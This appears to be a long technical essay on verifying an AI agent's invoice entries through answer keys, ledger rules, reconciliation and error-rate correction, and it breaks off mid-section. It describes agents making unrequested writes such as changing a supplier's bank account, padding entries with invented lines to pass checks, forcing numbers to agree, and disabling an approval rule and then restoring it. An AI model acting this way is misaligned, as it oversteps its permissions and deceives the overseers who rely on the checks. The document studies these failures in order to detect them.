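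In the telecom tasks, the test instead checks specific conditions. One function creates the problem, for example by switching a simulated phone to airplane mode. A second lists the steps that solve it, and a third checks that the phone is connected at the end. These conditions are easier to write than a complete expected database, and any solution that works passes. But they detect an unwanted change only if someone wrote a condition for it, whereas comparing the whole database detects the change without one.

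*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares tau2-bench's scores with the judgements of two people who read 120 airline and retail runs. After adjustment for how Im chose the runs, the scores and the people agreed about 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The test passed work that the people judged wrong in 7% of runs and failed work that they judged right in 11%. The best language-model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the people 74% of the time, even though it is much newer than most of the judges in earlier studies. The study is small, and Im was one of the two people, but it suggests that comparing databases is more accurate than having a language model judge transcripts, though still far from perfect.

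The comparison can fail good work when the known-correct answer allows too few outcomes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of one tau2-bench task and got the customer a better result than the expected one, which the test counted as a failure. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the answer include every end state that a successful agent could reach. Ignoring the steps the agent took to get there also helps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with the expected one in 507 business cases, and lets the agent look things up in any order or recover from a failed call.

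AppWorld, the test with simulated personal apps, checks whether the changes to its databases meet certain conditions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent sends payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. AppWorld's tests check which tables changed, confirm that no existing request was edited or deleted, and then match each new request to an expected one by its recipient.

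Abrich found that the tests pass a run that sends one coworker the same request twice, because both requests match the same recipient and the tests don't count them. Abrich changed correct runs by hand to see which errors the tests would accept. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work but accepted 6 runs with a duplicate write. Those 6 came from two of the five task types in which repeating the write changed any data. Adding one condition on the number of new records for each of the two types made the tests reject all 6 and still accept the correct runs. Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests' code, so these results show that the tests can miss duplicate writes but don't measure how often agents make them.

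In WorkArena, a test in which agents use business software through a browser, all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field passed when the check came after submission. The check relied on a script in the web page to detect extra fields, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased what the script had recorded. If the invoice company's agent works through a browser, the comparison should cover every field of the saved record rather than rely on the form.

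#### How often agents make extra changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a write the user hadn't authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Much of the 12.8% came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any write before a clarifying question counted as unauthorised. For clear requests, the figure was 4.1%.

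The designers chose tasks that tempt agents to do too much, so the rate in routine work may well be lower. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), one agent made an unrequested write in 9 of 465 tasks that asked only for information, and another did so in 2 of 466. Even a low rate matters if an unrequested write affects more than one invoice.

### One invoice, field by field

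Suppose scan 48213 is a three-line invoice for office chairs, with a pre-tax amount of €1,000.00, tax of €190.00 and a total of €1,190.00. The invoice also shows a bank account number that differs from the one in the supplier's record. The agent enters the invoice and, trying to be helpful, updates the supplier's bank details. The comparison looks like this:

| Field | Known-correct result | Rule | Ledger after the run | Result |
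|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier** | No. 204 | Exact match | No. 204 | Pass |
| **Invoice number** | 00417 | Exact match, as text | 00417 | Pass |
| **Total** | €1,190.00 | Within €0.03 | €1,189.99 | Pass |
| **Cost code** | Office furniture or small equipment | Either code | Small equipment | Pass |
| **Entries for this invoice** | 1 | Exact match | 1 | Pass |
| **Supplier's bank account** | Unchanged | No change | New account number | **Fail** |

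The supplier and invoice number must match exactly because a slightly different value identifies a different supplier or invoice. The invoice number should also have the right data type. If the ledger stored 00417 as a number instead of text, it would become 417, and a later search for the original might not find it. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent error of this kind, where everything the user could see looked right and only the type of a stored field was wrong. The paper's check compares types as well as values.

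The check on the total needs a small tolerance. The three lines cost €333.33, €333.33 and €333.34. If the ledger calculates 19% tax on each line and rounds it to the nearest cent, the tax is €63.33 per line, or €189.99 in all. The supplier calculated the tax on the sum and got €190.00. Neither figure is a mistake by the agent. Anthropic mentions the same problem in a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991.

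A tolerance of one cent per line covers the rounding. A 1% tolerance would be too loose, because it would accept any total between €1,178.10 and €1,201.90 and so hide a misread digit.

The company's accounting rules allow either cost code for chairs, so the known-correct result lists both. If it listed only one, the program would report an error whenever the agent chose the other, and people would learn to ignore its warnings. The list should come from the accounting rules. If the company instead adds any code the agent tends to use, more and more of the agent's mistakes will pass the comparison.

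A program that read only the invoice row would pass this run. But from the next payment run on, the company would send all payments for that supplier to the new bank account. A fraudster could exploit this by sending a fake supplier invoice with a different account number. Even if the supplier has changed banks, the agent's task was to enter an invoice, and someone should confirm new bank details with the supplier before anyone enters them. The company can also prevent the change by denying the agent's account write access to the supplier table.

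### Testing the check on an agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. In the tasks that the idle agent passes, the user asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing would.

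The company can find this problem by running the check on the starting database, without an agent. The check must fail for every case that requires a change. If it passes for one of these cases, it can't distinguish finished work from no work, and the company shouldn't use that case until it has fixed the check.

This test also finds more ordinary mistakes. If the copy of the ledger still contains the original entry for a past invoice, the check will find that entry and pass. The check may also search for the wrong invoice number and find no rows. If it only requires that every row it finds match the answer, it will then report success because no row fails to match.

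Barres and colleagues build a stricter version of the do-nothing test into the telecom tasks of tau2-bench. They apply the steps of the known solution and confirm that the task counts as solved only once all the steps are complete. For an invoice with three lines, the company could enter one line, then two, and confirm that the check fails both times. It should then enter all three correctly and confirm that the check passes, because a check that always fails would also pass the do-nothing test. The company could also test the check by introducing other errors on purpose.

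Cases where the right answer is to change nothing still belong in the set, because agents get them wrong. In 19.3% of Im's airline runs without extra safeguards, the agent made a write when it should have made none. The company should report these cases separately. Suppose a set has 80 new invoices and 20 that are already in the ledger. An agent that does nothing would score 20% overall but 0% on the new invoices. An agent that correctly enters 72 of the new invoices but re-enters 5 of the duplicates would score 87% overall, which hides its 25% error rate on duplicates. For the duplicates, the company can also require the agent to record which existing entry each invoice matches, so that doing nothing no longer passes.

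A few tasks change a record and then restore it, such as placing a hold on a payment and then releasing it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) found 9 of these among 206 tasks that involve writes. The final state can't show whether the agent did them, so the company has to look for both changes in the change log.

Im also tested the simplest kind of known-correct answer, which records only whether the agent should write anything. A program compared that answer with whether the agent had written anything. This check caught all 11 forbidden writes that the two people had confirmed in their sample, while the weaker judges passed 9 to 11 of them. But it caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to write and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Nearly every invoice calls for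 a write, so this check would pass almost all the entries with pre-tax amounts.

### Where known-correct results come from

The easiest source of known-correct results is past invoices that the company has already settled. The company has the scan, the entry and the payment, and if neither it nor the supplier has raised a problem since, the entry is probably right. The company can restore a copy of the ledger from just before the entry and have the agent process the invoice there. It also has to remove later records that reveal the answer, such as the payment and any report that lists the entry.

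The company can also repeat a past case many times, since an agent may fail on some runs and not others. Khurdi looked at 13 model-task pairs in which the model sometimes made an irreversible change outside the task. A single run showed no such change 80% of the time.

The main weakness of past entries is that they record what the company did, which may have been wrong. For example, a clerk may have entered a slightly too high total two years ago, causing an overpayment that nobody noticed.

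To get more reliable answers, the company can ask two people to enter the same invoice without seeing each other's entry or the agent's. If the entries match, that becomes the answer, and if they don't, a third person decides. If each entry takes four minutes, entering fifty invoices twice takes almost seven hours, plus time for the disagreements. This method catches slips like swapped digits, because two people rarely make the same one. It is less reliable when the invoice itself is misleading. If a supplier prints the pre-tax amount in large type where the total normally goes, both clerks may enter that amount as the total.

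In a parallel run, clerks enter every invoice as before while the agent enters the same invoices into a separate copy of the system, and a program compares the two. Only the clerks' entries take effect, so the agent's mistakes don't affect the real records. The comparison covers real, current invoices in their real proportions, but it is the most expensive method. At four minutes each, 1,000 invoices a day take about 67 hours of clerks' time, so a company would normally do this for a few weeks before it relies on the agent, and later only for a sample. Each clerk's entry must stay out of the agent's copy until the agent has entered that invoice, or the agent may reuse the entry or report a duplicate.

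Clerks also make mistakes. Suppose that among the 960 invoices from normal runs, the clerks get 10 wrong, none of them among the 30 the agent got wrong. The program then reports 40 differences. If the company treats the clerks' entries as correct, it will overstate the agent's errors by a third. A parallel run also misses some problems that can occur in the live ledger, such as two programs changing the same record.

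The company can place *seeded cases*, invoices with known answers, among the live ones. Seeded cases test the agent with its current model, prompt and tools, and can cover rare situations, such as a credit note in a foreign currency. Someone has to make them and keep them out of the accounts. They also contain only the difficulties their makers thought of, so a good score on them doesn't show how the agent handles unexpected problems.

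Finally, people outside the company can reveal a wrong record without being asked. A supplier that receives €1,000 for a €1,190 invoice will probably ask for the remaining €190. This evidence costs almost nothing and comes from someone with a strong interest in the right amount, but it comes late. If the complaint comes 30 working days after the entry, the company may have made 900 wrong entries by then, at 30 a day. A supplier that receives too much may also say nothing, so a month without disputes doesn't show that the records are right. The company's own payment is even weaker evidence, because it may repeat the amount in the wrong entry.

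#### Keeping seeded invoices out of the accounts

A seeded invoice that reaches the real ledger can cause a real payment and distort the tax return. The safest design is to keep it from getting there. If all the agent's reads and writes pass through a small gateway program, the company can do this:

1. It lists the scan numbers of seeded invoices in a register that the agent can't read.
2. When the agent works on one of these scans, the gateway sends its reads and writes to a copy of the ledger. The agent uses its normal tools and can read its own entry back.
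3. The gateway also holds back any email or payment instruction from that run.
4. The comparison program checks the entry in the copy.
5. Every night, another program searches the real ledger, the payment file and the outgoing messages for the scan numbers in the register. It should find none.

The company should send one seeded invoice through the whole process and confirm that it stays out of the accounts before sending more. It also has to exclude seeded runs from its daily counts, or 10 of them will raise a count of 1,000 invoices to 1,010.

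Without a gateway, the entry has to go into the real ledger, under a supplier whose record blocks payments, and someone has to reverse it before the accounts for that month close. This is much riskier because every report and every program that copies data from the ledger has to exclude the entry, and any that doesn't will spread it.

Seeded invoices should look ordinary, because the agent may treat an invoice differently if the supplier is called "Test Company". The company can take the layout of a real invoice and change the number, date and amounts. It shouldn't use the same invoice twice in the same copy of the ledger, because a good agent would reject the second one as a duplicate.

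### When the answer key is wrong

The collected answers form an *answer key*, which can have as many errors as the agent's results. Suppose the company tests the agent on 200 invoices. The agent gets 6 wrong, and the key is wrong for 4 others. The comparison counts all 10 as agent errors, so the agent's error rate looks like 5% instead of 3%. As the agent improves, errors in the key make up a larger share of the reported errors.

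The problem can be much worse in complicated tests. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models add features to existing software and hidden tests decide whether they succeeded. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the test.

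The true number may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. Invoice answers are simpler than software tests, so a company shouldn't expect 30% of its own key to be wrong. But OpenAI found four types of fault that could all occur in a set of invoices:

| Fault in SWE-bench Pro | A similar fault in a set of invoices |
|---|---|
| **Tests require details that the task never mentions** | The key accepts one cost code where the rules allow two |
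| **The task omits a requirement that the tests enforce** | The key expects delivery charges on a separate line, but the agent's instructions don't say so |
| **Tests check too little of the feature** | The key ignores the supplier's bank details |
| **The task points to the wrong behaviour** | The instructions ask for the pre-tax amount, but the key contains the total |

Of these faults, only tests that check too little let bad work pass, and they are hard to notice because nothing fails. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, but the AI agents chose it for only 4.1%. A company that uses a model to review its answer key should therefore have people look specifically for missing checks.

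A faulty key can greatly lower a model's score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test before a researcher found overly rigid grading, unclear tasks and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic also advises that if a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability.

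#### Settling disagreements

When the agent's entry differs from the key, the company should check which is wrong before counting an error. Two reviewers can each decide the correct value from the scan and the written accounting rules, without knowing which value came from the agent. OpenAI's engineers similarly formed their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior accountant decides and writes down the reason. If the key was wrong, the company corrects it, keeps the old answer on file and rescores earlier runs that used that answer.

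Frequent disagreement often means that the rule is unclear. In Im's study, the two people agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of runs, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%. They met, agreed to judge only the final state, and labelled the runs again separately, which raised their agreement on policy to 74%. They settled the remaining differences in a meeting and recorded a reason for each. Im then repeated the analysis using only the labels they had agreed on independently, and the main conclusions held. The invoice company can likewise recalculate its error rate without the disputed invoices. If the rate changes a lot, the company should clarify its rules before comparing agents.

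Reviewing only the mismatches biases the agent's score upward, because correcting the key can turn an apparent error into a success but can't do the reverse. If the agent's record and the key contain the same mistake, they match and nobody reviews them. Shared mistakes are quite likely in the pre-tax amounts, because an invoice that misled a clerk may also mislead the agent. The company should therefore also review some cases where the agent and the key agree.

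### Replacing old cases

A set of test invoices goes out of date even if every answer was right at first. Suppliers change their layouts, new suppliers arrive, and the company may merge two cost codes or move to new accounting software. An agent can then do well on the old set while making mistakes on current invoices. An outdated test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browsing tasks in a test called OSWorld had broken because the websites had changed since its release, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

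A set can also become too easy. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Once an agent passes nearly every case, the old cases can still show that a new prompt has broken something, but they are little help in judging which of two good agents is better.

The company could refresh its set every month by drawing some invoices at random from the past month, having two people enter each one, and removing old invoices from suppliers it no longer uses. When an accounting rule changes, someone should correct every answer that depends on it the same day. A small group of cases should stay the same so that the company can compare this month's agent with last month's. The company should report the results for that group separately.

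Invoices that the agent got wrong in live work belong in the set too. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. But a set of past failures is harder than ordinary work, so the agent's failure rate on it isn't an estimate of its error rate on live invoices. The company should also keep some cases away from the people who write the agent's prompt. If they adjust the prompt until every test invoice passes, they may have fixed only those invoices, and the company needs unseen cases to find out.

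## Checking records when the right answer is unknown

The company has known-correct results for only a few of its invoices, but it can check the others against things that must be true if the record is right. For example, the supplier has to exist, the lines have to add up, and the supplier's own statement should show the same debt. A record that fails a check needs attention. Because a wrong record can still pass, the company has to know which errors each check misses and use a more expensive check where those errors matter.

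### Rules the ledger can enforce

The cheapest checks are rules that the database applies to every write, whoever makes it. They take milliseconds and need no information from outside the ledger. This is how they would work for scan 48213, the invoice for office chairs that comes to €1,000.00 before tax and €1,190.00 in total:

| Rule | An error it catches | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
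| **Type:** the invoice date is a real date | 31 February | The delivery date instead of the invoice date |
| **Range:** the total is at most €50,000 | €119,000 instead of €1,190.00 | €1,910.00 instead of €1,190.00 |
| **Reference:** the supplier number exists | No. 2004, which doesn't exist | No. 240, a real supplier that didn't send this invoice |
| **Uniqueness:** no supplier has two entries with the same invoice number | A second entry for invoice 00417 | A second entry under the misread number 00411 |
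| **Lines plus tax equal the total** | Lines of €1,000, tax of €190 and a total of €1,000 | Lines of €1,000, no tax and a total of €1,000 |
| **Debits equal credits** | €1,190 owed to the supplier, with only €1,000 of costs and tax on the other side | The chairs booked as travel costs |

The last two rows are *invariants*, rules that every correct state of the database satisfies. If the lines and the tax don't add up to the total, the entry is wrong, but if they do, it may still be wrong. Suppose the agent mistakes the pre-tax amount for the total and leaves out the tax. The entry then has €1,000 of furniture on one side and €1,000 owed to the supplier on the other, so both invariants hold.

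The company can catch this error with a looser rule, such as flagging any entry without tax from a supplier that normally charges it. Some of these invoices really will be tax-free, so the ledger should send flagged entries to a person and reject only those that can't be right.

An invariant also tests nothing if the software calculates one side from the other. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, built a test from the financial statements of 43 large American companies. Some companies don't report total liabilities, so Panda calculated the figure by subtracting equity from assets. This suited the test, which had to start from error-free statements. But if a live ledger did the same, assets would equal liabilities plus equity even when the ledger contained mistakes. The company should find out which totals the ledger calculates and which the agent enters.

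Ordinary code, not a language model, should apply these rules. Panda changed one number in some of the statements, gave models a list of relationships to check, and asked whether each set was consistent. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the statements that had none. At that rate, a model checking the company's 930 correct records would flag more than 880 of them. One model raised no false alarms and found every error when the figures were exact, but the same model found only 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded, as they are in real statements.

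### Batch totals

A *batch total* is a sum someone calculates from the documents before the agent processes them. Afterwards, a program compares it with the sum of the entries in the ledger. This catches a missing invoice or a misread amount. It misses errors that cancel out, such as one invoice entered €90 too high and another €90 too low, and errors in fields other than the amount. Some companies add up numbers whose sum has no meaning, such as supplier numbers, because a mismatch reveals an invoice booked to the wrong supplier.

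A batch total shows that something in the batch is wrong, but not which invoice. Suppose 3% of entries have a wrong amount and the errors fall at random. A batch of 50 then has a 78% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). With 1,000 invoices a day, about 16 of the 20 batches would fail, and a clerk would have to check nearly 800 invoices to find 30 errors. With batches of 10, about 26 of the 100 batches would fail, and the clerk would have to check about 260 invoices.

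A clerk who spends five seconds on each total takes about 80 minutes to add up 1,000 of them. But if the clerk types the amounts into a spreadsheet, a program might as well compare them with the ledger one by one, which also shows where the errors are. Batch totals are most useful when the sum is already available, for instance when a supplier sends 40 invoices with a cover sheet that gives their total.

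### Matching an invoice to its order and delivery note

Many companies pay an invoice only if it matches both the order they placed and the delivery note from their warehouse. If each line of scan 48213 is one chair, a program checks that the company ordered three chairs at the invoiced prices and that three chairs arrived. This catches a supplier that bills for three chairs after delivering two, which no rule about the invoice alone can do. It misses errors in anything that isn't on the order or delivery note, such as the cost code, and it can't check bills that have no order, such as electricity.

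The program has to compare amounts that treat tax the same way. Orders often give prices before tax, so the order for the chairs may list €1,000. If the program compares that with the ledger total, which should include tax, it will pass an agent that wrongly entered €1,000 and flag one that correctly entered €1,190.

The match also depends on finding the right order, and models are bad at linking entries to documents. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models bundles of simulated invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers, and asked them to write accounting entries and cite the documents behind each one. When Gemini 3 Flash got the account and amount right, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions about citing lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points, while giving the model just the relevant documents lowered it by 26 points.

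A program can look up the order number printed on the invoice, or at least offer the agent only that supplier's open orders. The company shouldn't let the agent search the whole archive for an order that seems to fit.

### Recomputing a value from what the agent received

A program can redo the agent's arithmetic from the tool results in the log, as the monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues did. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested three checks of this kind, none of which needs the right answer or a second model:

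- **total_consistency** recalculates the total the agent reported, using the tool results from that run.
- **required_coverage** confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires.
- **tool_contract** checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce. It can raise an alarm as soon as a bad result arrives.

Recalculating the total caught 60% of failed runs. Adding the coverage check raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. For comparison, a statistical monitor that had learned what healthy runs look like caught 54% of the failures and raised false alarms in 17% of correct runs.

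Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in those same runs, so the 60% and 96% are somewhat too favourable. On 120 later runs with new tasks and unchanged checks, the figures fell slightly to 54% and 93%, again without false alarms. The later figures are more reliable.

The tool_contract check raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey deliberately corrupted the agent's information, but for most other kinds of fault it caught none. It checks the form of a result, so a wrong number in the right format passes.

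Dubey also used the checks to repair runs. When a check failed, the harness returned the run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Retrying without any explanation fixed 16% of 55 wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving any numbers, fixed 45%. Over all 120 runs, this raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any. Messages that also contained the numbers fixed 36%, even though nearly half of them included the correct total. The messages apparently helped more by giving the agent a reason to look again than by supplying the answer.

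These results are promising but narrow. The tasks used simulated tools or simple research loops, and most of the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. A stronger model probably makes fewer of the arithmetic mistakes that total_consistency is best at finding. Undoing a run is harder once the agent has written to a ledger, so the company should run these checks before the write.

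For scan 48213, suppose a text-recognition tool returns the three lines, the €190 of tax and the total. A program adds the lines and the tax, gets €1,190 and flags an entry of €1,000. Of the checks so far that catch an entry that leaves out the tax, whichever supplier sent the invoice, this one uses the fewest resources. It fails if the tool misreads the tax as €100 and the agent enters €1,100, because the recalculation gives the same number. Dubey says that such a plausible wrong value can be found only with an external reference. If the agent reads the image itself, there is no tool result to recalculate from, so the company needs a separate program to read the scan.

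### Queries that run but compute the wrong thing

The required_coverage check can confirm that the agent searched for duplicates before creating an entry, but not that the search was effective. If the agent searches for invoice "417" when the ledger contains "00417", the query runs without an error and finds nothing. The agent then enters the invoice a second time.

In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write database queries to answer 100 questions from a public test. With a plain prompt, 84 of the queries ran, but only 20 gave the right answer, so at least 64 returned a wrong answer with no error message. The 20% isn't a fair measure of what models can do, because they deliberately kept the setup simple and systems built for this test do much better.

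They then checked how the model had reached its correct answers, using a program to compare the tables, filters, joins and groupings in each query with those in a reference query. Across three prompts, between 46% and 59% of the correct answers came from queries that failed this comparison. A wrong query can give the right answer by luck. For example, a query that adds up unpaid invoices but forgets to exclude cancelled ones gives the right total until someone cancels an invoice.

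The figures of 46% to 59% probably overstate the problem, because the program sometimes rejected valid queries just because they were written differently. Each percentage is also based on only 20 to 24 correct answers. The study shows that lucky answers can happen, but not how common they are.

One of the prompts made the model write down its tables, filters and calculation in a fixed format before writing the query. With that prompt, the model got 24 answers right instead of 20, which could easily be chance. If a company's agent needs the same few queries every day, it is better to have a programmer write and test each query once, so that the agent supplies only the supplier and invoice number.

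### Reconciliation with an outside record

*Reconciliation* means comparing two independently kept records of the same facts. A program matches the items in both, then lists those that appear in only one and those whose amounts differ. Some differences are only a matter of timing, as when the supplier posted an invoice yesterday and the customer hasn't recorded it yet.

The choice of outside record determines which errors the company finds. A bank statement reveals a payment that left the account twice but appears once in the ledger. It doesn't reveal the error in the €1,000 entry for scan 48213, because the company paid the amount in the ledger. The supplier's statement does, since it shows €190 still unpaid. But if the supplier charges for a chair that never arrived, its invoice and statement contain the same mistake, and the company needs the delivery note to find it.

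Reconciliation is slower than the other checks, since suppliers may send statements only once a month. It also takes people's time, because someone has to explain each difference.

### How well agents do this work themselves

The company could also have an agent do the reconciliation. In 2025 the research group Penrose tested something similar in AccountingBench, where models closed the books of a real software company from a year of its financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* quotes Penrose as saying that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month.

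A 1% error on a balance of €2 million is still €20,000, and a balance can be nearly right only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Each month also starts from the previous month's closing balances, so uncorrected errors carry over.

The best current evidence comes from APEX-Accounting, a test by Mercor, which makes tests and training data for AI models, and Ramp, which sells finance software. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 160 tasks in ten simulated companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. When each model tried every task eight times, none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. On 58% of the tasks, no model got everything right on any attempt.

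Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists a higher top score of 71.5%, but on 100 tasks instead of 160, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. According to the same page, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

The tasks are harder than entering invoices, and the designers chose sets of tasks on which three leading models had done badly. The test also grades only the agent's final message, so an agent that described the right entry but posted a wrong one could get full marks.

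A reconciliation can miss an error when both records omit the same item. In one task, an agent had to compare a law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the matching account in the firm's general ledger. Both showed $0.00, so the agent reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no adjustment. But both left out $23,500 of attorney fees that belonged in that account and were in an expense account instead. The agent had found the bills for those fees, yet treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

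Benchek and colleagues also classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Most of the failures, 59% to 79% depending on the model, were mistakes in reasoning, and none involved tool use. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An entry like that can balance and use valid accounts, so the ledger's rules wouldn't stop it.

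### Passing a check without doing the work

Suppose the agent misses a €40 delivery charge, and the ledger rejects the entry because the lines don't add up to the total. The agent can read the scan again and find the charge, or it can add a €40 line called "rounding difference", and the ledger will accept either correction.

An experiment by Tumpati and colleagues shows both the benefit and the danger of letting an agent see a check. After a model submitted its entries and a balance sheet, a program calculated the balance sheet that the entries implied and reported any differences from the submitted one to the model. The model could then revise its answer once. With this feedback, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for all three models tested.

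But 23 of the bundles contained documents that contradicted each other, so the right response was to report the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet. The feedback made models worse at this. The share of contradictions they correctly identified fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (12 of the 23 bundles), 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, though the Gemini drop could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the list of differences led the models to make the numbers agree instead of checking whether the documents did.

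Dubey's repairs didn't cause this problem, probably because the agent could usually find the right answer in the tool results it already had. Feedback seems to help when the agent made the mistake and hurt when the documents are wrong. When the ledger rejects an entry, the message should therefore tell the agent that the invoice may contain an error and that it can hand the invoice to a person. Nobody has tested whether such a message is enough. The message also shouldn't give the missing amount, since Dubey's agents did at least as well without it and an agent told that €40 is missing could invent a line for that amount.

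The company can also keep some checks out of the agent's sight by running them after the write and reporting the results only to clerks. It can log every rejected attempt and have a person review entries that passed only after the agent changed an amount. The transcript may help the reviewer, because Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes models that notice a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of the final entry or contradict it.

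### The right result by a forbidden route

All these checks examine the record, but an agent can produce a correct record in a way the company doesn't allow. Suppose the ledger requires a manager's approval for invoices above €10,000. The agent switches the rule off, enters a €12,000 invoice correctly and switches the rule back on. The settings then look unchanged, but no manager approved the invoice.

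In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases in the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench. They had GPT-5 judge whether the agent had also followed the proper procedure in the runs that the test counted as successes. The share of these runs with at least one violation ranged from 27% with GPT-5 as the agent to 78% with Mistral-Large-3.

This range is often too high for what the company wants to know. A run counted as a violation if it failed any of six criteria. It could fail by misstating a policy to the customer, getting a price wrong in conversation or leaving a question unanswered. In the airline runs, only 24% to 35% of the violations were breaches of the rules on what an agent may do. An agent that enters invoices has no customer to mislead, so most of the other violations are less relevant to its work.

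The estimate also depends on the judge, which in GPT-5's case was the same model as the agent. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in about 94% to 95% of them. The judge was therefore usually right when it reported a violation, but this review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, so the true share could be higher.

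The invoice company can check many procedural rules with ordinary code instead of a judge. For each entry above €10,000, a program can look for a person's approval timestamped before the entry. It can also search the change log for settings changes made with the agent's credential. These checks catch the agent that switches off the approval rule, but they miss violations that depend on meaning, such as getting a manager's approval by describing the invoice misleadingly.

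### Where the second record has to come from

An approval log, order, delivery note or bank statement is useful for checking an agent's entry only if the agent can't add to it or change it. Otherwise, the agent can make the record match a wrong entry, even without any attempt to deceive. For example, to clear a mismatch, it might change an order from two chairs to three because it treats the invoice as more up to date.

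The second record must therefore come from a source the agent can't write to, either directly or through another program:

| Second record | When the company can rely on it |
|---|---|
| **Order** | The agent can read the purchasing system but not change it |
| **Delivery note** | Warehouse staff record what arrived, without copying the quantity from the invoice |
| **Bank statement** | A separate program downloads it from the bank |
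| **Supplier's statement** | It arrives in a mailbox where the agent can't edit or delete messages |
| **Payment file** | Never as a check on amounts, because a program copies them from the ledger |

The payment file is the easiest of these to mistake for an independent record, because the agent has no access to it. The company can test for hidden copying by changing one amount in a test copy of its systems and letting the nightly programs run. If the second record changes too, it can't serve as a check on that amount.

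## Measuring the error rate and testing the checks

Suppose the company combines its checks into one program, runs it on the 960 records from runs that ended normally, and gets 52 flags. The number of wrong records may be higher or lower than 52, because some flags are false alarms and some wrong records pass without a flag. To estimate that number, the company has to know how often the program makes each kind of mistake.

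### From flags to an error rate

A check's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong records that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of right records that it leaves unflagged. If the program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record wrong** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Record right** | 28 | 902 | 930 |
| **Total** | 52 | 908 | 960 |

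Although the program flags only 3% of correct records, more than half of its flags are false alarms because correct records outnumber wrong ones 31 to 1.

Before anyone opens a record, the company knows only the bottom row. It can still work backwards from it. Let r be the true error rate and f the share of records that the program flags. Flags come from wrong records that the program catches and right records that it flags by mistake:

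f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms with r gives:

f = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r + (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives:

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the share of answers that a judge model calls correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version the company needs, which corrects a failure rate.

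The program flagged 5.4% of records, so the estimate is (0.054 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.77, or 3.1%. That is 30 of the 960 records. The company can't use the formula to identify which 30 they are.

The flagged rate can be higher or lower than the true error rate. With this program, the two are equal when 13% of records are wrong. The flagged rate is too high below that point and too low above it. If a bad update made 30% of records wrong, for example, the program would flag only about 26%.

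### How wrong the corrected rate can be

The company never knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, and the estimate depends heavily on the second. With the same 52 flags, different assumptions about specificity give these results:

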